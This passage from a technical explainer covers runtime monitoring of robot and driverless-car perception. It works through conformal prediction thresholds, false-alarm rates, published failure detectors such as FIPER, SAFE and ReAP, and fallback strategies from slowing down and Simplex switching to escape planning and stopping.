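That meaning is useful because it lets engineers derive a threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is a calibrated probability of failure, reacting is worthwhile when:

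p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed failure))

If a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a failure probability of about 0.1%. Calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities. Among 1,000 held-out scenes with a failure probability of 0.1%, engineers should expect one failure, which is too few to tell 0.1% from 0.3%.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

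Conformal prediction works even if the network's probabilities are wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version. Suppose a network classifies the road ahead. Engineers have 99 labelled scenes that were not in its training data, and they accept an error rate of 10%.

1. For each scene, they compute a score: 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
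2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They take the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where n is the number of scenes, α is the error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so they use the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new scene, they form a prediction set from every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. When the network gives "open road" 94%, the set contains only that label, and the car can drive on. When it gives "open road" 60%, "barrier" 30% and "vegetation" 10%, the set contains both "open road" and "barrier", and the monitor can raise an alarm.

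The method works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. Statisticians call this chance coverage.

The argument requires the scenes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making minimal assumptions about the data and none about the model, here the network. A bad network therefore gets the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets may be too large to be useful.

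A lower error rate requires more data. With 99 scenes, the lowest possible rate is 1%, which puts the threshold at the largest score. A rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 scenes.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over scenes. Out of 10,000 scenes, the sets might contain the correct label in 9,000 of the 9,900 ordinary ones and in none of the 100 with a chain, and coverage would still be 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the version above tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy groups too often, and that, in general, no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input. Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each group they know about, such as night scenes. But each group needs its own labelled examples, so this doesn't work for objects that nobody anticipated.

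The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With any one set of 99 scenes, the true coverage could easily be 87% or 93%.

Coverage also does not directly limit missed failures. The network's errors may all occur in scenes where the prediction set contains a single wrong label, and those scenes raise no alarm.

For monitors that watch a robot's actions, the guarantee usually concerns false alarms. Engineers calibrate these monitors only on successful runs, so the threshold limits how often a successful run raises an alarm. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) prove such a limit for FIPER, their monitor for robot arms and other manipulators. They note that a similar result for failures would require examples of failure.

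### From single frames to whole runs

A low false-alarm rate per frame can still produce a high rate per run. At 1% per frame, 63% of 100-frame runs would contain at least one false alarm if the frames were independent. However, consecutive frames are neither independent nor exchangeable.

Engineers treat each run as one example by using only its highest score. With 99 successful calibration runs, they set the alarm threshold at the 90th smallest of these maxima. At most 10% of new successful runs should then raise any alarm, provided they are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

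Scores often change in a regular way during a normal run, so a constant threshold can be too loose at some moments and too tight at others. FIPER and *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for vision-language-action models, can instead set the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. Engineers choose the margin so that no more than the permitted share of successful runs ever crosses the threshold.

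In FIPER's tests, the constant threshold raised false alarms on 13% of successful runs and the time-varying one on 16%, although the permitted rates averaged 5.5%. The guarantee did not strictly apply, because the researchers deliberately altered the conditions for some test runs and had used one set of runs both to train and to calibrate the monitor. FIPER's best overall score came from a simpler threshold, calculated separately for each moment, which has no guarantee for whole runs. It caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs.

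### When conditions change

Conformal guarantees hold well when the test data resemble the calibration data. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) used camera images to predict whether three systems, including a simulated racing car, would stay safe. The conformal limits they set on the calibration error were meant to hold 95% of the time and held 96% to 98.5% of the time.

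A change in the images can undo this. One network in the same study classified whether an image showed the racing car in a safe position. It misclassified 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe on normal images, but 53% on images that a forecasting network had generated and that differed strongly from the training data. Adjusting the network to each new image, without labels, reduced the 53% to 7%.

Statisticians have extended conformal prediction to some changes of this kind. If engineers know how the mix of scenes has changed, they can give more weight to the calibration scenes that resemble the new conditions. For example, if a car was calibrated mostly by day, they could give its few night scenes more weight before it drives at night. Reweighting doesn't help with a scene that has no counterpart in the calibration data.

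Another extension adjusts the error rate α as the robot works:

new α = old α + γ · (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the correct answer was outside the last prediction set and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one set in ten misses, so the long-run miss rate stays near the target even if conditions drift. This works only if the robot learns the correct answer soon after each prediction. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check a second later, but a car that labels a chain as open road may not discover the error until it hits the chain.

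Engineers can also calibrate on deliberately varied runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate *SAFE*. For one model on a real arm, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

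### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses a prediction set to decide when a robot should consult a person. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which one the person means.

A language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. Ren and colleagues used 400 labelled scenarios to set the conformal threshold, and corrected it so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out, and if several do, it asks the person to choose. For tasks with several steps, they score a whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence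 in any of its correct steps, which extends the guarantee to the full plan.

Ren and colleagues tested the system on two real robots:

| | Sorting toy food on a table | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Task completed without any help | 38% | 51% |
| Robot asked for help | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of trials |

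The plans met their targets, but completion in the kitchen fell 9 points short. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the software has described the objects correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the person answers correctly.

Meeting the guarantee took a great deal of human help, partly because the researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, was biased towards certain answer letters. In a test without the physical robot, its plans were still correct 87% of the time because it asked for help in 86% of cases.

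### Rare failures and frequent false alarms

KnowNo's scenarios were often ambiguous, but a perception failure on the road may be very rare. Suppose a network fails in 1 of every 10,000 frames. A monitor catches 95% of the failures and raises false alarms on 1% of normal frames. In a million frames, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 95 | 5 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 |

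If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per frame and raises about 100 real alarms in a million frames, it also raises about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. At 10 frames per second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, with a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

Tests with many failures don't show how far false alarms can outnumber real ones when failures are rare. The real-robot data for *SAFE* contained 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. With its constant threshold, FIPER caught 59% of failures and raised false alarms on 13% of successes. If it had the same rates on a robot that failed in 1 of every 100 runs, it would raise 59 real alarms and 1,287 false ones in 10,000 runs.

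One remedy is to react only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million frames. But a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. If half of all false alarms were followed by another, three in a row would occur about 2,500 times in a million frames.

Waiting for repeated alarms also delays the response. At 10 frames per second, a car travelling at 45 mph covers about 4 metres while the monitor waits for a third alarm, and 18 metres while it waits for a tenth. Uber's Tempe software similarly delayed braking by one second to guard against false alarms.

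FIPER adds up its scores over a short recent window. In tests, this greatly reduced false alarms compared with using only the latest score, and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up scores from the whole run could improve accuracy further but raised alarms much later. Römer and colleagues concluded that the whole-run total recognised failed runs mainly because they lasted longer than successful ones.

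FIPER also raises an alarm only when two warnings occur together, one for unfamiliar images and one for uncertain actions. With the constant threshold, requiring both warnings instead of either one cut false alarms from 57% to 13% of successful runs. But it also reduced the share of failures caught from 93% to 59% and delayed the average alarm from 20% to 45% of the maximum run time.

Whether one real alarm in a hundred is acceptable depends on how the robot reacts. By the cost formula above, reacting to every alarm in the million-frame example is worthwhile if a missed failure is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. A brief slowdown on an empty street could easily meet that condition, but hard braking on a motorway might not.

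## Do uncertainty scores catch the errors that matter?

A threshold on an uncertainty score can separate failures from successes only if the score differs between them. To test whether scores rise before failures, researchers run a monitor alongside a robot or a perception network and compare its alarms with the failures that occurred. In the tests below, nothing responded to the alarms, so the results show only how well the monitors detected failures.

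### Recall, precision and AUROC

In the runway test, the monitors rejected 97 of 202 wrong outputs, a recall of 48%. They also rejected 311 of 798 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 39%. Their precision, the share of rejected outputs that were wrong, was therefore 24% (97 of 408). When every error counts equally, recall equals Guerin and colleagues' Safety Gain divided by the hazard of the unmonitored network.

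Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 87% that Lee and Har found when they made small changes to a robot model's weights was an AUROC of 0.87.

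A score with a high AUROC can still miss most failures at a practical threshold, because the area includes thresholds that are far too sensitive to use. If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 means a recall of only about 30% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. AUROC also doesn't reflect how early the alarm comes or how rare failures are, and that rarity strongly affects precision. Many robot-arm studies therefore also report the time of the first alarm and the balanced accuracy at a chosen threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successes without a false alarm, and, as with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

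### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that a network is right about familiar images and wrong about unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. A network can misclassify a familiar image and classify an unfamiliar one correctly, so they want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch.

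One of their examples is a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. It correctly classifies 93.7% of the original test images. Accuracy falls to 80.4% when the researchers brighten the images by a factor of 2, and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. It is unclear whether the images at factor 2 should count as out of distribution. A perfect detector of unusual inputs would reject all of them if they do, including the 804 in every 1,000 that the network gets right, and accept all of them if they don't, including the 196 it gets wrong. In either case, the detector would get a perfect score but would not be a good monitor.

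To see how much this matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unusual inputs. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are slight changes designed to fool a network. They tested two types of network on each of the 27 pairings, which gave 54 cases.

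They first simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs by using the labels. On new kinds of object, where the network cannot be right, this detector's median recall for errors was below 93%, because it missed every mistake the network made on ordinary images. Recall was lower for altered images and attacks. Precision fell as well, since the detector flagged many of those images that the network had classified correctly.

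Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the test. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an image only if its features fall within the range of the training features, clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unusual inputs. Engineers who ran only the usual test, on unusual inputs, could therefore pick the wrong monitor. They also raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%, by removing training images that the network got wrong from the monitor's examples of normal images.

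These were small photographs, not robot data, but later work on robots has accepted the distinction. *SAFE* argues that treating every new situation as a failure is too strict for a robot model meant to handle new tasks. When Römer and colleagues tested FIPER, they included a monitor that measures how far an image lies from clusters of familiar ones. It raised false alarms on 76% of successful runs. They still use novelty as one of the two warnings that FIPER requires.

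### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), an earlier driving study, shows the same difference between novelty and error. The researchers used a network that turns camera images into steering angles to keep a simulated car in its lane at 30 mph. Their test set contained 265 failures, in which the car left the track. Some happened in extreme weather or at night, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and some in sunshine with networks the researchers deliberately made faulty.

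They set each monitor's threshold on normal sunny drives and checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. Besides Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, they tested two older monitors. SelfOracle compresses and rebuilds each camera image, which works badly for unfamiliar images, and ThirdEye uses heat maps of the network's attention. The first two columns below average over all three warning times:

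| | Recall | Precision | Recall 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 82% |

Dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles, but almost two-thirds of its alarms were false. Running more passes did not help. Dropout was also slower, taking 13.6 milliseconds per image compared with 2.5 for the ensemble of five.

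SelfOracle measures only how familiar the image is. It caught 95% of failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those that faulty networks caused in sunshine, where the images were ordinary. The ensemble of five caught 92% of the failures in sunshine.

The results are also weaker in some conditions than the averages suggest. Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, but in extreme weather more than half of the alarms from the ensembles of five and ten were false. Three seconds ahead, the ensemble of five caught every failure in extreme weather but only 70% in moderate weather. Earlier work in this simulator had found that three seconds' warning was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. The results for each method use the confidence level that worked best in these tests, which engineers could not know in advance.

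### People the detector does not find

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to detect when an object detector has missed a person, an error that leaves no box to check. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8, a widely used detector, had missed anyone in it. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, by converting each set into a short list of numbers and measuring the angle between the two lists. It is trained to make this angle large for unsafe images.

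On 2,693 everyday photographs of people, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.93. Three detectors of unusual inputs scored between 0.52 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Guérin and colleagues' argument predicts this result, because the photographs resembled the training data and YOLOv8's errors on them had little to do with novelty.

Zimmermann and colleagues then used the monitor to filter the photographs, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. YOLOv8 missed 35.7% of the people in all the photographs and 15.5% of those in the photographs that passed the filter. When the unusual-input detectors were used as the filter instead, YOLOv8 still missed about 35% of the people in the photographs that passed.

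Part of this advantage came from the training labels, which the unusual-input detectors did not have. A monitor trained on the same labels but with DINO's features alone left 30.9% of people missed. One that used both networks' features and an ordinary output layer instead of the angle left 16.3% missed. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the two networks' features with examples of real misses, and little came from the angle.

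The gate worked much less well on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, it reduced the share of people YOLOv8 missed from 70.9% to 65.8%. In bad weather, the case most relevant to driving, the share fell from 33.9% to 28.6%. The paper's conclusion reports that 85% of people were found in both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, but its results table gives an average of 34.2% for the unfamiliar kinds. On sketches, two of the unusual-input detectors did better than the trained monitor, so novelty can be a useful sign of error when the images really are unfamiliar.

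Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of images the gate rejects, so it is unknown how much it reduces availability. They also count every missed person equally in their label, whether the person is close to the camera or far in the background.

### Robot arms on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

For a robot arm, the error that matters is usually a failed task, such as a dropped pot, a missed grasp or a drawer left open. *SAFE* trains a small network on recorded successes and failures to predict failure from the internal features of a vision-language-action model. The researchers collected 780 runs of 13 tasks on a real arm, and half of the runs were failures. They trained the detector on ten tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this with five different splits.

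The better version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.87 on new runs of the tasks it had trained on, but 0.64 on the three unseen tasks. If the scores were bell-shaped, as above, that would lower recall from about 62% to 22% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. No other method in the comparison did better on the unseen tasks. In simulation, the average AUROC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

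The simplest confidence signals did poorly in the same tests. On the real arm, the probability and entropy of the model's action symbols had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. Thresholds also did not transfer reliably to new tasks. In three of the five sets of tests, successful runs of unseen tasks raised more false alarms than the conformal setting was meant to allow.

FIPER does not need recorded failures. To detect unfamiliar images, it uses a fixed network with random weights and a second network trained to copy its outputs on successful runs. The copy is accurate only for familiar images, so the gap between the two networks' outputs serves as a novelty score. To detect uncertain actions, FIPER generates many action sequences and computes their entropy, which stays low if the robot has several plans that are each clear.

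Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They used models trained for a single task, not vision-language-action models. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, ranging from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair. The real tasks needed only ten successful runs each for training and calibration.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested their version of SAFE's detector, trained on deliberately varied runs, on a real arm with new objects, new tasks and changed lighting. For the model discussed in the previous section, even the improved detector had an F1 score well below that of a constant alarm. For a second model on the same arm, the original detector scored 0.75, a constant alarm would have scored 0.77, and the improved detector scored 0.81. These scores average over nine threshold settings, including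 some that allow very frequent false alarms, so a well-chosen setting might do better. The AUROC values in the same study cover only part of the threshold range and are not comparable with those of *SAFE*.

A perturbation-based detector needs no training on failures or new tasks, but its performance varied widely in Lee and Har's 6,000 simulated runs. The average AUROC was 0.87. It was 0.96 when they moved the objects in tasks about spatial relations and 0.64 when they moved them in tasks about handling different objects. Varying only the model's random starting numbers gave 0.48.

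### How early the alarm comes

A correct alarm is of little use if it comes after a pot has hit the floor. Timing can also distort a detector's score. In one of the simulators that *SAFE* uses, a run ends when the robot succeeds or time runs out, so failed runs are always the longest. A detector could separate them perfectly from successful runs just by counting seconds. The researchers therefore cut all runs of a task to the same length before computing the AUROC.

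People also marked when each failed run had gone wrong, and the detector often raised its alarm before that point. For one model in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures after only one time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score may have reflected how hard the starting situation was rather than a mistake in progress.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to anticipate failures. It trains one network to recognise signs of failure in the current camera image, and a second to predict how the first network's features will change if the robot carries out its proposed actions. The monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is too high. When the proposed actions were replaced with actions from another run of the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so its predictions depended partly on the actions and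 not only on the scene.

They compared ReAP with SAFE's detector and FIPER on four robot models in simulation and on three tasks with a real robot. The balanced accuracies were:

| | SAFE | FIPER | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| π0, simulated | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Fast-WAM, simulated | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Folding cloth, real | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
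| Stacking plates, real | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Picking up cubes, real | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

ReAP was the most consistent of the three, though not always the most accurate, and its alarms tended to come earlier. With OpenVLA, its first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 81% for FIPER, with a missed failure counted as 100%. Across the four simulated models, ReAP's average was 41%. The prediction step added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the robot model took.

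On the real robot, Liu and colleagues trained and calibrated the monitor on runs of the same three tasks, so the results do not show how it would perform on new tasks. SAFE's detector lost most of its accuracy on such tasks. FIPER's scores in this table also range from 0.51 to 0.87, so one good result is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on another robot.

### Errors made with confidence

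These scores stay low during some failures because of how they are calculated. An ensemble raises no alarm when all its members make the same mistake, and a novelty detector raises none when the network misinterprets an ordinary scene. FIPER can also miss failures because it requires two warnings before it flags a run. If the robot meets an unfamiliar object and every sampled action sequence contains the same wrong movement, only one of the two warnings occurs, so FIPER classifies the run as normal.

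Lee and Har cite evidence that vision-language-action models fail this way. Under changed conditions, the models sometimes ignore the instruction and repeat a movement memorised in training. A robot may reach smoothly for the spot where the bowl used to stand. Small changes to the model's weights may not alter such a firmly learned movement, which could be one reason for the AUROC of 0.64 on some tasks with moved objects.

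Detectors trained on recorded failures can catch some confident errors because they learn what failure looks like instead of relying on the model's uncertainty estimate. SAFE's detector, ReAP, the missed-person monitor and the driving monitor RiskMonitor all work this way. But they need examples of the kinds of failure they are meant to catch. Even then, some failures show no visible mistake. In the *SAFE* tests, people reviewing the recordings marked certain runs as failures only at the last moment, because the robot had been doing the right thing too slowly.

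## What should a robot do when its confidence is low?

Engineers designing the fallback that follows an alarm must decide what triggers it, what the robot does next, and when the robot may return to normal operation.

The trigger for a fallback is often an uncertainty score that passes a threshold, but other events can cause one too. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a driverless car might have to break off a trip, including flash ice, a failed power supply, a lost radio link and passengers who interfere with the controls. The reason limits what the car can still do. A car with a dirty camera may be able to reach the shoulder using its lidar, while a car whose steering has failed can only brake.

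### The distance a reaction uses

A robot keeps moving while it reacts. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, it needs:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car moving at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay and another 22.5 metres while braking at 5 m/s², so it stops in 30 metres. If the alarm for the chain goes off when the car is 20 metres away, the car hits the chain at 10 m/s.

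At 30 m/s, a typical freeway speed, a car with the same delay and braking needs 105 metres to stop. If it instead hands control to a person who needs ten seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, it travels 300 metres before that person can respond.

### Slowing down and widening margins

The mildest reaction is to slow down. At 7.5 m/s, the car needs about 9 metres to stop instead of 30, and its camera captures more images of the chain as it approaches. This works if the brakes respond, the drivers behind can cope with a slower car, and the object becomes easier to recognise at close range.

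A robot can also keep its speed and stay further away from anything doubtful. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that does this for mobile robots. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, names the hazards in the camera image. If it finds a wet-floor sign, the software marks the floor around the sign as unsafe. The software divides its map into cells and counts how often it has observed each cell as safe or unsafe. The robot may enter a cell only if the share of safe observations exceeds a threshold, so a higher threshold keeps it further from a hazard wherever the observations conflict.

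CORE then changes the robot's planned movement as little as possible while meeting this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here h is the distance to the edge of the unsafe zone, and α is a function that grows with h. If α(h) is 0.5 × h per second, a robot 2 metres from the edge may approach it at up to 1 m/s, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.25 m/s. The condition doesn't restrict movement away from the zone. Ravichandran and colleagues state that the method depends on perception identifying the hazard before the robot enters the zone. If the network never detects the chain, the software puts no margin around it.

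### Looking again

A robot can also collect more information before it continues. In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), a robot takes another scan whenever its evidence doesn't settle whether the next position is free. If it reaches the limit on scans from one spot, it stops instead of moving on.

Ferreira and colleagues describe other ways to get a second look. Software can remove fog or water drops from the image, a backup sensor can replace a broken one, and a higher-resolution sensor can examine just the doubtful area. The higher-resolution sensor may be too slow or use too much energy to run all the time.

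A second look may let the robot identify a chain that fills a few dark pixels, but not an object outside the network's categories. Ferreira and colleagues advise against relying on a better answer when reacting to such objects.

When one sensor's reading is uncertain, a robot can also rely on past observations and other sensors. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that uses a camera to read the traffic light and a microphone to detect an ambulance. The car's software keeps a probability for each possible situation and updates it with every observation. When the camera network is uncertain, the software either discards the image or gives it less weight.

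Suppose the software puts the probability of a green light at 10%, and a smeared image then yields 80% for green. If red and green were equally common in the training data, a normal update would raise the probability to 31%, while discarding the image would leave it at 10%. The car therefore keeps waiting, which is the safer error. Traffic lights change, so the earlier estimate becomes less useful with time, and the car eventually needs a clear image or another source of information.

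### Switching to a simpler controller

If a robot can no longer rely on its normal controller, a simpler one can take over. The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces to the computer scientist Lui Sha. Simplex has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can prove safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them.

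The rule must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, and the car, travelling at a steady 15 m/s, needs 30 metres to stop. If the software checks the distance ten times a second, the car covers another 1.5 metres between checks, so the rule must switch while an obstacle is still at least 31.5 metres away. At greater distances, the complex controller can drive without restriction. Its errors don't affect the guarantee, which depends on the distance measurement, the switching rule, the simple controller and the brakes.

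Perception failures are harder to handle because the distance measurement may come from the network that has just failed. If the network misses the chain, the switching rule detects no obstacle and nothing triggers the simple controller to brake. Steering to the shoulder is no easier, since the car has to find the shoulder first. Ferreira and colleagues note that simple controllers that work without learned perception are often hard to design, so many systems just brake or hand control to a person.

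Some robots have another sense to rely on. The walking robot in *PROOF* can continue without vision because its legs give it information about the ground. But touch does not reveal everything nearby. In *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (2026), a humanoid robot that has fallen beside a wall collides with it when getting up without using vision.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, extended Simplex to perception by giving the safety layer its own obstacle detector. This detector uses lidar and geometric rules instead of a neural network. It determines only whether something is there, not what it is, and is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

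y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the detection method. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the detector would be guaranteed to detect a half-metre obstacle from 40 metres away. With the delay and braking used above, the car could travel at up to about 17.7 m/s and still stop in time. A thin hanging chain might not meet the condition at any useful distance.

The original version can only respond by stopping fully, and it does so even for some harmless obstacles beside the car's lane. The 2026 version, Synergistic Simplex, lets the two layers exchange information to avoid unnecessary stops. The safety layer can first send the planner the missed obstacle's position and request a new plan. It then checks the new plan and brakes only if that is also unsafe.

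The safety layer can also use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those further away. In simulation, this let the car complete 7 of 10 runs past an obstacle in the next lane, compared with 1 of 10 for the original design.

Using a network's output in the safety layer could undermine the guarantee, so Bansal and colleagues restrict which outputs the layer may use. They exclude any output that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault in it could corrupt both the detector and its backup. They allow lane detection because it neither feeds obstacle detection nor depends on it. A shared cause such as glare could still disrupt both at once, and the guarantee covers only cases where obstacle detection fails alone.

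Suppose a lane error alone has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe outcome, a missed obstacle alone has an 80% chance, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. If both functions fail and their effects are independent, the paper's formulas give a 90% chance of an unsafe outcome without a safety layer, 50% with the original version and 70% with the new one. The new version gives up some protection against double failures in return for fewer unnecessary stops.

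Both versions also assume that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move. The guarantee still holds for an obstacle moving away from the car, but not for a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### Keeping an escape route open

A fallback is not always available. A delivery drone can land if its camera network fails over a field, but not if it fails over a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by making the fallback part of the normal plan. The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which software plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

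1. At each step, the software computes a normal plan and an escape plan. The escape plan may use only measurements that don't depend on the network, such as the drone's speed and tilt.
2. The escape plan must end in a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. This is a set of states in which the robot can remain safe without the failed perception, such as standing on clear ground with its motors off.
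3. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the rest of the escape plan is still usable after the robot has carried out that action.
4. If there is no alarm, the software plans again. If there is one, the robot follows the rest of the escape plan and then stays in the recovery set.

The software accepts an escape plan only if it works for every wind disturbance and position error within set limits. In a simulated road crossing, the drone kept the option of landing on the near side and slowed down until it found a plan that reached the far side, and only then crossed. Another simulated drone, which looked for an escape only after its vision failed, came down on the road. When a drone was already descending to land, the escape was to climb away.

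This protection slows normal operation and depends on choosing the error limit well. A higher limit makes the robot move more cautiously all the time, while a lower one makes it fall back more often. The alarm must also come no later than the first error beyond the limit, because the escape plan starts from the last position estimate the software accepted. The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor.

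For an imperfect one, Sinha and colleagues use a form of conformal prediction that limits missed failures instead of false alarms. It needs recorded runs in which perception failed. With n such failures and a chosen error rate δ, the probability of staying safe throughout a run is at least:

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1)

With 99 recorded failures and δ = 4%, the guarantee is 95%. Reducing the total risk to 1% takes at least 100 recorded failures, because with fewer the monitor has to raise an alarm every time. Like other conformal guarantees, this one weakens if conditions differ from those of the calibration runs.

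### Stopping

Many robots stop as their fallback because their designers assume that less movement means less risk. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that this approach also relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle, and they list cases in which stopped driverless cars blocked emergency services. How safe it is to stop depends on the machine and where it is.

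| Machine | Risk of simply stopping | Better fallback | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | It blocks an aisle | A stop is usually enough | Brakes |
| Drone | It falls if its motors stop, and hovering drains the battery | Land on clear ground or climb away | Motors, tilt and speed sensors, a known safe area |
| Walking robot | It may topple if it freezes in mid-step | Finish the step and stand, or walk without vision | Leg motors, balance sensors |
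| Car on a freeway | Traffic behind may hit it | Reach the shoulder or an exit | Steering, brakes, a view of the adjacent lanes |

Even for a robot arm, staying still may not be the best choice. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares several fallbacks for an arm working near battery terminals. Holding still reduced task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with moving back, and did not measurably improve safety. Minimal corrections to the arm's movement left it in danger more often.

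*CarryOn* (2026) uses retreat as a fallback for a household robot arm. The robot carries out its planned actions but stops before the first one that would bring its gripper too close to an obstacle. If that is the next action, the arm moves away from the nearest obstacle and slightly upwards, then checks again. Unlike holding still, retreating requires a working estimate of where the obstacles are.

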